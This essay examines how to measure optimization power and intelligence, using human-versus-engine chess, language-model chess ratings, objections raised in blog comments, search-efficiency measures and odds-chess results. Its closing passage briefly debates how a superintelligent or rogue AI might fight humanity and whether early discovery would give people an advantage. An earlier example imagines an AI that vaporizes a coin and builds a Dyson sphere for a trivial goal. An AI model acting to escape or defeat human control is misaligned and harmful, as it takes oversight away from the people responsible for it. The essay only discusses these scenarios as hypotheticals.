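Bilalić and colleagues give Carlsen's rating as 2851 and Stockfish 16's as above 3550. Its successor, Stockfish 17, is rated around 3640 on engine lists. Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014. The Free Press Journal's *Team Liquid's Unbeatable Magnus Carlsen Scoops Back-To-Back Chess At Esports World Cup* (2026) still described him as world number one in August 2026, when he won the Esports World Cup chess title without losing a game.

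Bilalić and colleagues write that a 700-point gap gives the engine about a 99.9% chance of winning, so Carlsen would need about 1,000 games for a chance of one win. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 98.3%, so Carlsen would average 1.7 points per 100 games. Those points could all come from draws, so we can't get his win rate from the formula alone. The gap itself is only approximate because the two ratings come from separate pools.

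Deep Blue, which ran on specialized hardware, and AlphaZero are no longer in use. By the mid-2000s, engines on ordinary computers had become too strong for the best human players. AlphaZero's developers released ten of its games in December 2017, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero soon made AlphaZero's methods widely available. In 2020, Stockfish adopted some neural-network techniques and became the strongest engine again.

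To find out whether people had learned from the machines, Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to examine over 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021. For each year, they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65, together with their opponents. They excluded fast games, everything after move 60, and the first ten moves, which elite players often know by heart.

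The best players' decisions improved fairly steadily over the four decades, and the juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. Across the years, the top 20's rate of agreement with Stockfish correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, compared with 0.18 for the seniors. Engine strength and the top 20's agreement rate both rose over time, so the correlation alone can't show that engines caused the improvement. The juniors' sharp improvement is better evidence, though the internet also gave them easier access to other people's games.

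### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models learned chess from text, and for a long time most played it badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested a range of models against an engine whose levels have estimated chess.com ratings. Only OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, scored above the site's average rating of 611.

Training on chess made a large difference. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on the game, based on its results against different levels of Stockfish. The same paper cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general-purpose model. It seems unlikely that GPT-3.5 Turbo is so much better than most of the models in *LLM CHESS*, so the gap in ratings probably comes largely from how each test presented the game and set its scale.

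General models were much stronger by late 2026. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight engine opponents, with ratings tied to those on the website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale. Their own model, Queen, which joins a small language model to a Leela Chess Zero network, reached 2697 after seven rounds of training on its own analysis. One of those rounds appeared to lower its rating by 105 points, but that may be noise because each rating is based on only 32 games.

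Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 ordinary positions, counting a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Gemini avoided mistakes in 89.0% of positions and Queen in 97.1%. If mistakes were independent, Gemini would play 40 moves without one in about 1% of games, and Queen in about 31%.

The largest comparison comes from Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle make models play each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,838 chess games there among 39 language models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1437. These ratings predict that Gemini 4 Carbon would score 0.77 per game against GPT-6 Astra. The order changes quickly: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in earlier standings, described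 in The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, but Gemini 3 Flash is now twelfth at chess.

Game Arena sets its weakest model's rating to zero, so a rating of 1648 there does not imply the strength of a moderately good club player. Adding a weaker model would raise all the other ratings without changing how the models play. The three models that appear in both studies give a rough idea of how the scales relate.

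| Model | Lichess scale (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Game Arena scale (Plomecka and colleagues) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 1315 | 886 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1134 | 937 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 701 | 1121 |

The last column would be constant if the scales differed only in their zero points, but it varies by more than 200 points, perhaps because one study used few games or because the opponents or reasoning settings differed. Depending on which row we use, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a Lichess rating from about 2530 to 2770. The lower figure is just below the median International Master, the title under grandmaster, and the higher one is just above the median grandmaster.

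### Perfect play in noughts and crosses

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child who has mastered the game and a computer that has searched every line of play will therefore always draw against each other. If a random player would draw against a perfect opponent one time in eight, each draw counts as 3 bits of optimization power for both the child and the computer. Extra speed, memory or intelligence can't raise either score, as long as both players keep to the rules.

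"Perfect" needs a more exact definition when opponents make mistakes. Two players may both be certain never to lose, while one sets more traps and wins more often. If utility is the chance of winning, their policy-level scores differ. Their scores are equal again if both play the policy that wins most often against the given mix of opponents, because no policy can do better.

Players can fall short of perfect play even in a game known to be a draw. Researchers have proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, yet the models that Plomecka and colleagues tested at checkers are spread over 1,375 rating points. Even a chess position with only a few pieces can be too hard for an expert. In 1978, Ken Thompson's program, playing from a table of perfect moves, defended with a king and rook against the king and queen of the grandmaster Walter Browne. A perfect attacker needs at most 31 moves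 to capture the rook, and the rules allow 50. Browne failed on his first attempt, but after long study he tried again and took the rook on move 50.

Nearly everyone believes that chess from the starting position is also a draw, but nobody has proved it. Regan argues that if so, ratings have a ceiling too. Suppose a strong engine could draw a tenth of its games against any opponent. It would average at least 0.05 points per game, and no opponent could earn a rating more than 512 points above its own by playing it. If it could draw half of its games, the limit would be 191 points. Regan thinks today's chess engines may already be near the ceiling, and that Go may have more room left.

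## Small targets that are easy to find, and the cost of search

A winning policy in the 40-turn model of chess scores 133 bits, but a program that only prints ten million zeros can score 9,999,999 bits. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this kind of case in a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is the simplest version of the objection that the measure ignores the structure of a domain.

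Ord compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must match. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a random string has a 2 in $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ chance of qualifying, and either solution scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. If 1% of the bits in one good song could be changed freely without spoiling it, there would be at least $2^{100{,}000}$ solutions, and the score would be at most 9,900,000 bits. The song scores lower, although producing one seems far harder than repeating a digit.

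Ord also asked about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If the answer takes ten million bits to write down and only two strings are correct, perhaps because the best route works in either direction, then solving the problem scores exactly as much as printing zeros.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* made the same objection with two tasks from computer science. The first is to find $y$ such that $x + y = z$, given $x$ and $z$, which is just subtraction. The second, the Boolean satisfiability problem, is to choose which letters in a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", should be true and which false to make the whole formula true. If $y$ has 300 binary digits, and the formula has 300 letters and only one solution, a random guess succeeds at either task one time in $2^{300}$, so both score 300 bits.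 Subtraction takes about 300 simple steps, but every known method for satisfiability takes enormously long on the hardest formulas. A fast method would also make it possible to quickly solve every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The commenter saw little use in a definition that gives a calculator program the same score as a fast method for satisfiability.

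### Hills, gradients and games of chance

Optimization power depends on the size of the target, not on whether the surrounding space guides a search toward it. Shane Legg pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if everything slopes toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there are no slopes or they lead the wrong way.

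In the same thread, Phil Goetz gave the example of choosing a list of numbers as close to zero as possible. If each number has 1,024 possible values, setting them all to zero scores 10 bits per number, or 10,000 bits for a list of 1,000. Making the list longer raises the score without limit but never makes the task harder.

Another commenter imagined landscapes in which the agent prefers higher ground. Suppose two maps each have about a million squares, so reaching the single highest square scores 20 bits on either map. A climber who always steps to the highest neighbouring square will get there if the map has one hill. If the map has 100 hills with bases of equal area, a climber who starts at a random spot reaches the highest summit only one time in 100 and otherwise gets stuck on a lower one. The commenter thought an agent that can find the highest of many peaks must be more powerful than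 one that can only climb a single hill.

We can detect this difference if we test the same climber on both maps. If a sixteenth of the second map is typically at least as high as the place where the climber gets stuck, the climber's average score there is about 4.2 bits instead of 20. But if we see one agent at the top of the first map and a different agent at the top of the second, we have to give them equal scores. The commenter therefore wanted to define power relative to a whole class of landscapes, averaging over the class.

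Domains also differ in how far skill can change the result. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described a range from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack, where it makes a small one, to chess and Go. The roulette wheel in the table is fair and has 37 numbers, and the figures for the other games are invented. A blackjack player who chooses moves at random wins 30% of hands, and the best possible player wins 45%. A chess player who chooses moves at random beats a certain opponent one time in a million, and the best player nearly always wins.

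| Game | Score for a win (bits) | Random player's average | Best player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, betting on one number | 5.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Blackjack | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Chess | 19.93 | 0.00002 | nearly 19.93 |

The difference between the two averages measures the room for skill, which is zero in roulette, about a quarter of a bit in blackjack and almost 20 bits in chess. The score for a single win does not measure this. A win at roulette scores three times as high as a win at blackjack, even though skill cannot make a roulette win more likely.

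The same reader asked what happens when a domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. Suppose there are eight outcomes and the best two can't happen. The best achievable outcome scores 1.42 bits if we count all eight equally, but 2.58 bits if we leave out the impossible two. A baseline that reflects what tends to happen in the world avoids this problem because it gives impossible outcomes a probability of zero.

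### Power and impressiveness

Yudkowsky replied to the hill example that the commenter was trying to measure effort, while his own measure was meant to capture only the size of the target. He didn't think we could call a space easy or hard to search without saying who is searching. Natural selection works by small mutations, so two designs are close together for it if only a few mutations separate them. A human engineer may get from one design to another in a single thought even if thousands of mutations lie between them. He added in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that natural selection moves along a smooth slope in small steps, while a human can use calculus to jump ahead.

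He answered Ord similarly. A mind too dim to notice that a string of zeros would work might have to adjust the bits one at a time, and if it learned only whether the whole string was right or wrong, it wouldn't know which bits to change. The same mind might find it very easy to sing MP3 files. Finding the string seems simple to us because we immediately think of a short program that does it, and we don't notice the work of inventing that program.

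Yudkowsky therefore separates the power exerted in solving a problem from the difficulty of finding an algorithm that solves it. He thinks that when people call something impressive, they mostly mean this difficulty, and that we should define it using the more basic notion of optimization, by asking how rare good algorithms are among all possible programs. This approach ranks Ord's tasks in the expected order. Finding a program that prints the zeros takes at most 20 bits of optimization if a 20-bit program can do it, while finding one that produces a pleasant song takes far more if the shortest such program is 5,000 bits long.

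In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who could write Deep Blue as easily as we compute the Fibonacci sequence. This programmer would give Deep Blue little credit, but it would beat Kasparov just as often. He also pointed out that people regulate their breathing and heartbeat without feeling any effort, although part of the brainstem and many genes are continuously at work on it.

The measure could account for how easy a target is to find if we chose a different baseline. People who have lost their keys look first in the most likely places, so their search order works much like a probability distribution. If we used that order as the baseline, obvious solutions would get high probabilities and therefore low scores. Yudkowsky objects that this would bring our own intelligence into the problem. Someone else in the thread proposed converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing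 their targets. Legg replied that one can always do this by listing the options from best to worst and pointing to the first, but that making the list already amounts to solving the problem.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's answer to Ord is the assumption that the searcher learns only whether a string is right or wrong. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* objected that this changes the problem, and that the first task would still be much easier than the song if a tester graded each attempt. Suppose the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs differ. A program can start with a random string and work from left to right, each time flipping every bit from its current position onward. Each flip affects only one pair, and the program keeps the flip if the number of differing pairs falls. It finishes after at most 9,999,999 tests. A random MP3 file, however, is noise, and changing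 a few bits only produces slightly different noise, so a listener's ratings would help very little. The first task is therefore easy partly because the domain can provide feedback that a wide range of searchers could use.

Yudkowsky also used checkers to argue that the objection has an absurd consequence. By 2008, a program could provably play correctly from the standard starting position. If having an easy solution meant that a task needed no optimization, he reasoned, playing checkers would no longer need any, because a computer could do it "as deterministically as water running downhill". Some readers took this conclusion for his own view, and one protested that a problem doesn't stop requiring optimization because somebody knows the answer. A later comment, apparently also by Yudkowsky, calls the program the "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)" optimizer for checkers from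 that position.

This seems right as far as raw power goes. A proof about checkers doesn't change how rarely a random player would hold a strong opponent to a draw, so the solver should get the same score as before the proof. The people who wrote the solver deserve the credit for finding the solution.

But the reply leaves the objection mostly unanswered, because counting programs doesn't separate Ord's two tasks, subtraction and satisfiability. A program that solves satisfiability by trying every combination of true and false is only a few lines long, so it is about as easy to find as a program that subtracts. The tasks differ in running time, so a measure of impressiveness would need a time limit, as the baseline of random programs did.

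Yudkowsky's claim that difficulty depends on the searcher is also more convincing for single problems than for families of problems. For any one formula with 300 letters, there is a program that stores the 300 correct values and prints them, and some mind might contain that program, but no mind can store the answers to all formulas of every length. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem quickly. If they are right, the difficulty is the same for every searcher that runs an algorithm. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he told Ord that it is more natural to talk about optimized performance on many problems than on one. With a single problem, a description of the goal may be no shorter than a description of the output.

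Yudkowsky also told Legg that we shouldn't confuse the mental effort a problem seems to need with the optimization power exerted in solving it, or either of them with the intelligence used. Legg objected that Yudkowsky had introduced the bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, yet a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky's distinction lets the raw score stand as a measure of optimization power, but accepting it means granting most of Legg's point, since we can't judge whether a mind is powerful from a high score on one problem.

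### Exhaustive search

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that if we ignore time and resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. Such a search always gets the maximum score and requires no insight.

When a critic repeated this under *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong replied that the measure already accounts for the resources used in searching, because it is based on the outcome actually achieved. An AI that is still searching when someone smashes it after a year has achieved nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that exhaustive search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years, so the metric wasn't well defined. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm by itself has no single score. The score belongs to a particular system, which includes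 the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it.

Suppose a computer tests a million options a second out of $2^{100}$ equally likely ones, in no useful order, and reports the best it has found when time runs out. The formula for the best of $k$ draws gives the computer's expected score.

| Time allowed | Expected score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30.0 |
| 1 year | 45.7 |
| 10 years | 49.0 |
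| $4 \times 10^{16}$ years | 100 |

Armstrong's score of zero is therefore right only for a program that reports nothing until it has finished. The program in the table does quite well within a year, but after that each further bit takes twice as long as the one before, and reaching the ceiling would take millions of times the age of the universe. So once we state a deadline, exhaustive search no longer reaches the ceiling on large problems.

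The critic eventually accepted that this objection was largely ineffective, but still thought "optimisation power" was a misleading name for something that applies to one problem at a time. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* preferred more conventional measures, such as the time and money it takes to find a solution, or the number of trials. These don't require knowledge of the unsearched parts of the space, and they hardly depend on its size.

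The raw score can also be very low when an agent uses enormous resources. Another commenter there described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power a search of the universe for any sign that someone tricked it. It still scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not coming up heads anyway.

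### Dividing by resources

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution is stupid by this standard, since human engineers use vastly less time and material. He also mentioned an alternative, which *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes as dividing by the optimization that went into the system beforehand.

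Dividing bits by running time gives strange results even for the simple searcher in the table. It scores 3 bits a minute if we stop it after ten minutes, but only about 0.000009 bits a minute if we let it run for ten years. The same program on the same hardware looks roughly 300,000 times less intelligent because we let it run longer.

Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense and that a production function would be far closer to reality. We could use such a function to calculate how much an increase in any one input would add. A random searcher that has made 1,000 guesses has gained an average of 0.011 bits per guess, but its next guess will add only about 0.0014 bits. To know what more computing power would achieve, we need the gain from further guesses, but division gives us the average over past ones.

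Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimization power by resources was very naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same utility function. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Bits are logarithmic, so the second mind used only twice as many operations to find a result $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as rare.

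He was not convinced that production functions would do better, because a partial derivative also divides output by resources, just in small amounts. His main worry was that division suits interchangeable things, like bushels of wheat or computing cycles. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and it isn't clear how many resources someone uses when they write a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories. Market prices don't help when we want to measure the intelligence of the economy that set them.

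Search methods also use different resources, so which method is more efficient depends on which resources are scarce. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared gradient descent with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck. Annealing may need millions of evaluations, but it requires no knowledge of the problem beyond the utility function. Gradient descent needs the slope at each point, which may be hard or impossible to compute.

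Yudkowsky also considered the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that a rational system should divide its resources among tasks so that moving a unit from one to another would never help. If we could assume this, we could work out how much each resource is worth to the system. But if a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two of processing, an observer can't tell whether memory is that valuable or the mind makes poor use of its processors.

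In the end he conceded that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. Human engineers rank above natural selection because, given 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, they would produce far better designs than biology has. This comparison shows which is more intelligent but not by how much. A comment on *Aiming at the Target* makes a similar distinction, using "power" for an agent's resources and "intelligence" for the cleverness of its source code. Under these definitions, a clever agent with far fewer resources can still outdo a stupid one.

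The partial ordering doesn't rank Yudkowsky's two minds, because the one that achieved more also used more resources. As a commenter noted, we don't know what either would do with the other's resources. If the first mind reached only 41 bits with two trillion operations, it would be worse at that budget, but it might still be better at one trillion if the second mind needs more than that to get started. In that case neither ranks above the other overall, and it is most informative to report how each one's score changes with its budget, which is very nearly a production function. A few years later, Yudkowsky (2013) moved in this direction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposing to describe "returns on cognitive reinvestment" with return-on-investment curves.

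Another commenter doubted that efficiency always matters. The commenter argued that something is a resource only if it could have been used for another goal. An agent has nothing to save its resources for beyond its ultimate goals, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently it uses resources to satisfy all of those goals together. This is correct from the agent's point of view, but someone choosing between two designs still wants to know which could do the same job with fewer resources.

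### Efficiency compared with blind search

Researchers have since tried to define efficiency precisely. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and the experience it needs. A system therefore gets more credit for mastering an unfamiliar task if it started with little relevant knowledge and saw few examples. This resembles Yudkowsky's alternative of counting prior optimization. Deep Blue would do poorly, because its programmers supplied most of its chess knowledge.

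Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare the cost of an agent's search with the cost of a blind one. They wanted a measure of intelligence that applies to organisms without brains. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. If $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the expected cost of reaching a goal by a random walk through this space, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected cost for the agent, its search efficiency is

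$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

An agent that does no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and each additional unit means the search cost is ten times lower. One unit equals 3.32 bits. The cost can be energy or any other quantity that adds up over moves, though both worked examples use time.

The first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical trail. It takes roughly 100 seconds to cross 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Based on how fast the cells drift when they move at random, Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a blind walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so $K$ is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for the time a random walk takes gives a slightly lower $K$, between 1.88 and 2.00.

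The second example is a flatworm that loses its head when researchers put it in a barium solution, then takes 37 days to grow a new one that tolerates barium. Tolerant heads differ from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years. This gives a $K$ of about 21, or 70 bits.

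Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but it depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes must change. If changing three were enough, $K$ would be about 3. If the blind search had to choose ten from all 138,026 sequences in the data, rather than from the 2,700 that turned out to matter, $K$ would be about 38. They acknowledge that $K$ is only as good as the model of blind search behind it, and see it as an advantage that anyone calculating $K$ has to state that model openly. The worm's figure seems too uncertain to compare with the amoeba's, though both organisms probably do much better than chance.

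$K$ has a simple relation to optimization power when the blind search consists of independent random guesses. Matching a result worth $\mathrm{OP}$ bits takes $2^{\mathrm{OP}}$ guesses on average. If $n$ is the number of guesses that the agent's budget would have paid for, then

$$K \log_2 10 = \mathrm{OP} - \log_2 n$$

So we subtract the logarithm of the resources instead of dividing by them. The table does this for Yudkowsky's two minds, assuming that each guess takes 1,000 operations, and for an exhaustive search for the one correct answer among $2^{40}$ possibilities.

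| Search | Optimization power (bits) | $\log_2 n$ | Efficiency (bits) | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mind, a trillion operations | 40 | 29.9 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Second mind, two trillion operations | 80 | 30.9 | 49.1 | 14.8 |
| Exhaustive search | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0.3 |

The second mind now comes out far ahead, as Yudkowsky thought it should. Exhaustive search gets only 1 bit, because never trying the same option twice halves the average number of attempts. Subtracting the logarithm therefore handles the complaint that the measure ignores time much better than dividing does, at least when the only resource could have been used for guessing.

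Chis-Ciure and Levin write that comparing an agent with a random walk automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but it adjusts only for the size of the space, not for its slopes. The comparison therefore doesn't help with Ord's example. A program that prints ten million zeros does about as much work as one random guess at the string, so nothing is subtracted from its 9,999,999 bits. Its $K$ is about three million, compared with 21 for the flatworm.

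## Ability, luck and starting advantage

Optimization power describes what happened, but when we ask how able an agent is, we usually want to know what it would do over many attempts and in other situations. Suppose three people each want a million pounds by age 40, and only one person in a thousand manages it. One builds a business, another wins a lottery and the third inherits the money. Each scores about 10 bits, but we would expect only the business owner to have much chance of doing it again from nothing.

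Her score comes mostly from skill, the lottery winner's from luck, and the heir's from a good starting position. Most real successes come from a mix of all three.

### What repeated trials remove

Averaging over repeated trials greatly reduces the effect of luck. An agent that picks one outcome at random from a very large space averages 1.44 bits, while an agent that draws two and keeps the one it prefers averages 2.16 bits. In a single trial, the first agent still does better one time in three, because the best of the three draws is equally likely to be any of them. If each agent repeats the trial 100 times, the first agent has the higher average less than one time in a thousand.

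Many achievements happen only once, so we can't average them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky allows for scoring a plan instead of its outcome if we know more than the agent about the plan's likely consequences. But the agent may know more than we do, and Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that we will then underestimate its power, because plans that look poor to us keep working. The main sign of this is that the agent's average results are consistently better than we predicted, which we can notice only after several results.

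Averaging over repeated trials doesn't remove the effect of a starting advantage, because the agent has it in every trial. If we reran the heir's life a thousand times from the reading of the will, the heir would have a million pounds at 40 in nearly every run, and the average score would stay close to 10 bits. If we reran the lottery winner's life from the purchase of the ticket, the ticket would almost always lose.

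To remove the advantage, we have to change the baseline so that the reference agent starts in the same position. If nearly everyone who inherits a million pounds still has it at 40, the heir's score then falls almost to zero. But a baseline that starts too late also removes advantages the agent earned. The day before the business owner sells her company, anyone in her position would be about to become a millionaire, so a comparison that starts on that day gives her almost no credit for the years she spent building it. Whoever sets the baseline has to decide which advantages the agent was given and which it earned.

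### Wealth, tools and a computer that can't move

Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that looked unlikely beforehand. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth lets people outsource intelligence. Instead of inventing an iPhone, they can buy one that clever engineers have already designed. On this view, the engineers did nearly all the optimization in the phone, and a buyer who picks the best of eight equally likely models adds only 3 bits.

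This reply explains where the improbability comes from, but not whom to credit for it. If we want to predict what someone can bring about, we should count their money, because it lets them get the phone. If we want to know how clever they are, we should compare them with people who have as much money. The reply also fits some kinds of wealth better than others. If someone discovers oil under their garden, nobody's intelligence put it there, although selling it takes other people's work.

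Tools cause the same difficulty. A commenter on *Optimization* wrote that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could make only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. As with the taco, we can choose a baseline that accounts for the place. Suppose one typical person in eight could build a motor vehicle in that workshop, and one castaway in a thousand could build a wooden bicycle. The builder would then score 3 bits for the motor vehicle and about 10 for the bicycle. He scores higher for the cruder vehicle, though his skill is the same in both places.

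Another commenter asked whether we could standardize the measure enough to say if a wagon built in 1850 took more optimization than a car built in 1950. As with the Corolla, the answer depends on how much of the optimization we credit to the builder and how much to the surrounding economy.

An agent may also have ability but no way to use it. A reader of Yudkowsky's asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if no human were there to move its pieces. Someone replied by asking how one could distinguish its intelligence from that of a heavy metal box if it had no means of acting at all. A third person joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but couldn't communicate.

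A disconnected Deep Blue achieves nothing, so its score is no higher than a tree's. But if each were given a screen for showing chess moves, Deep Blue would start to win games and the tree would not. Ability therefore seems best understood as the score an agent would get under stated conditions, which may differ from its present ones.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened up unequal games by giving odds, which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces. This varies the starting advantage without changing the rules. In 2023, the blogger titotal used odds in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to find out how large an advantage an amateur needs against Stockfish 14.

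titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. The Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game with equal pieces, and he thought his real chance was lower still. He set up the positions on Lichess and played the site's strongest level. The last column below converts each handicap to bits by asking how many times more likely it made a win.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | titotal's win rate | Value of the handicap to him (bits) |
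|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.3 million (estimate) | 0 |
| Rook | about 2% | 14.7 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | 19.3 |
| Queen | about 90% | 20.2 |

When Stockfish played without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, he started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%, and exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave him with 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. When Stockfish played without a rook, he lost about 20 games before his first draw and needed about 30 more to win one. A rook is worth nearly as many points as two bishops, but it sits in the corner during the opening, so at first Stockfish was playing with almost its full strength. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

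Skill and advantage also don't simply add up, because an advantage is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and 200 to one rated 900. For an average eight-year-old it may be worth only 50, because both players will soon lose a piece by accident anyway.

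Commenters on the forum version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish is a poor choice for this test. Stockfish picks the best move against a perfect opponent, but when it is a queen down, every move loses to such an opponent. A human expert would complicate the position and wait for mistakes. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached a rating of 2500 on chess.com while deliberately giving away his queen in every game. One commenter noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often runs away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which makes the win easier because the king can no longer defend.

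### Engines that specialize in odds

Several people outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted its engine and networks to play with missing pieces against strong but fallible humans. Before that, the best result for an engine playing grandmasters without one of its knights, with 15 minutes a side, was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The new network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two.

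The table gives some later results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Times are listed as minutes per player plus seconds added for each move.

| Date | Handicap | Time | Opponent | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | Awonder Liang | 8–2 |
| By January 2025 | Knight | Longer games | Awonder Liang | 1.5–2.5 |
| By July 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
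| July 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| February to December 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Liang's scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), which also announced an eight-game match at knight odds with much more time. A message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) shows Benjamin leading that match 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose it. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Nakamura had expected the missing rook to help him more than it did. Nakamura had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

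The 2026 result comes from an open challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games with three minutes each plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names Xiong as the only one of them to win more games than he lost. Wins against the engine took over 70 moves on average. Kaufman, who runs the bots, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

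Thinking time made a large difference at rook odds too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates from the opponents' ratings and the scores that Leela performed like a 2909-rated player in blitz but only like a 2321-rated player when the humans had 90 minutes. Even then, the humans had to play nearly perfectly to win with an extra rook. None won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

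These results largely overturn titotal's estimate of what a queen is worth. In March 2025 Kaufman put the break-even point against the queen-odds bot in 5+3 games at a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550, while titotal's break-even point was 1200. The games differed in speed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for speed alone to explain. Stockfish's results set only a lower limit on how much skill can make up for a missing queen.

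The baseline also matters when we score the engine. Suppose a missing rook costs a player 600 rating points, and Leela wins without a rook against a player rated 2166. If the reference player is as strong as that opponent and has all their pieces, the win is worth 1 bit. If the reference player also starts without a rook, it is worth about 5 bits. The second figure is a better measure of Leela's skill, while the first is closer to what we would want to know if we were betting on the game.

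### Why a closed game may mislead

titotal was responding to an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, who can expect to lose without knowing how. titotal answered that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish beats him without its queen, which is false. People who discovered a rogue AI early might have an advantage of that size, since it would still depend on them for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might also defeat a more intelligent one that didn't.

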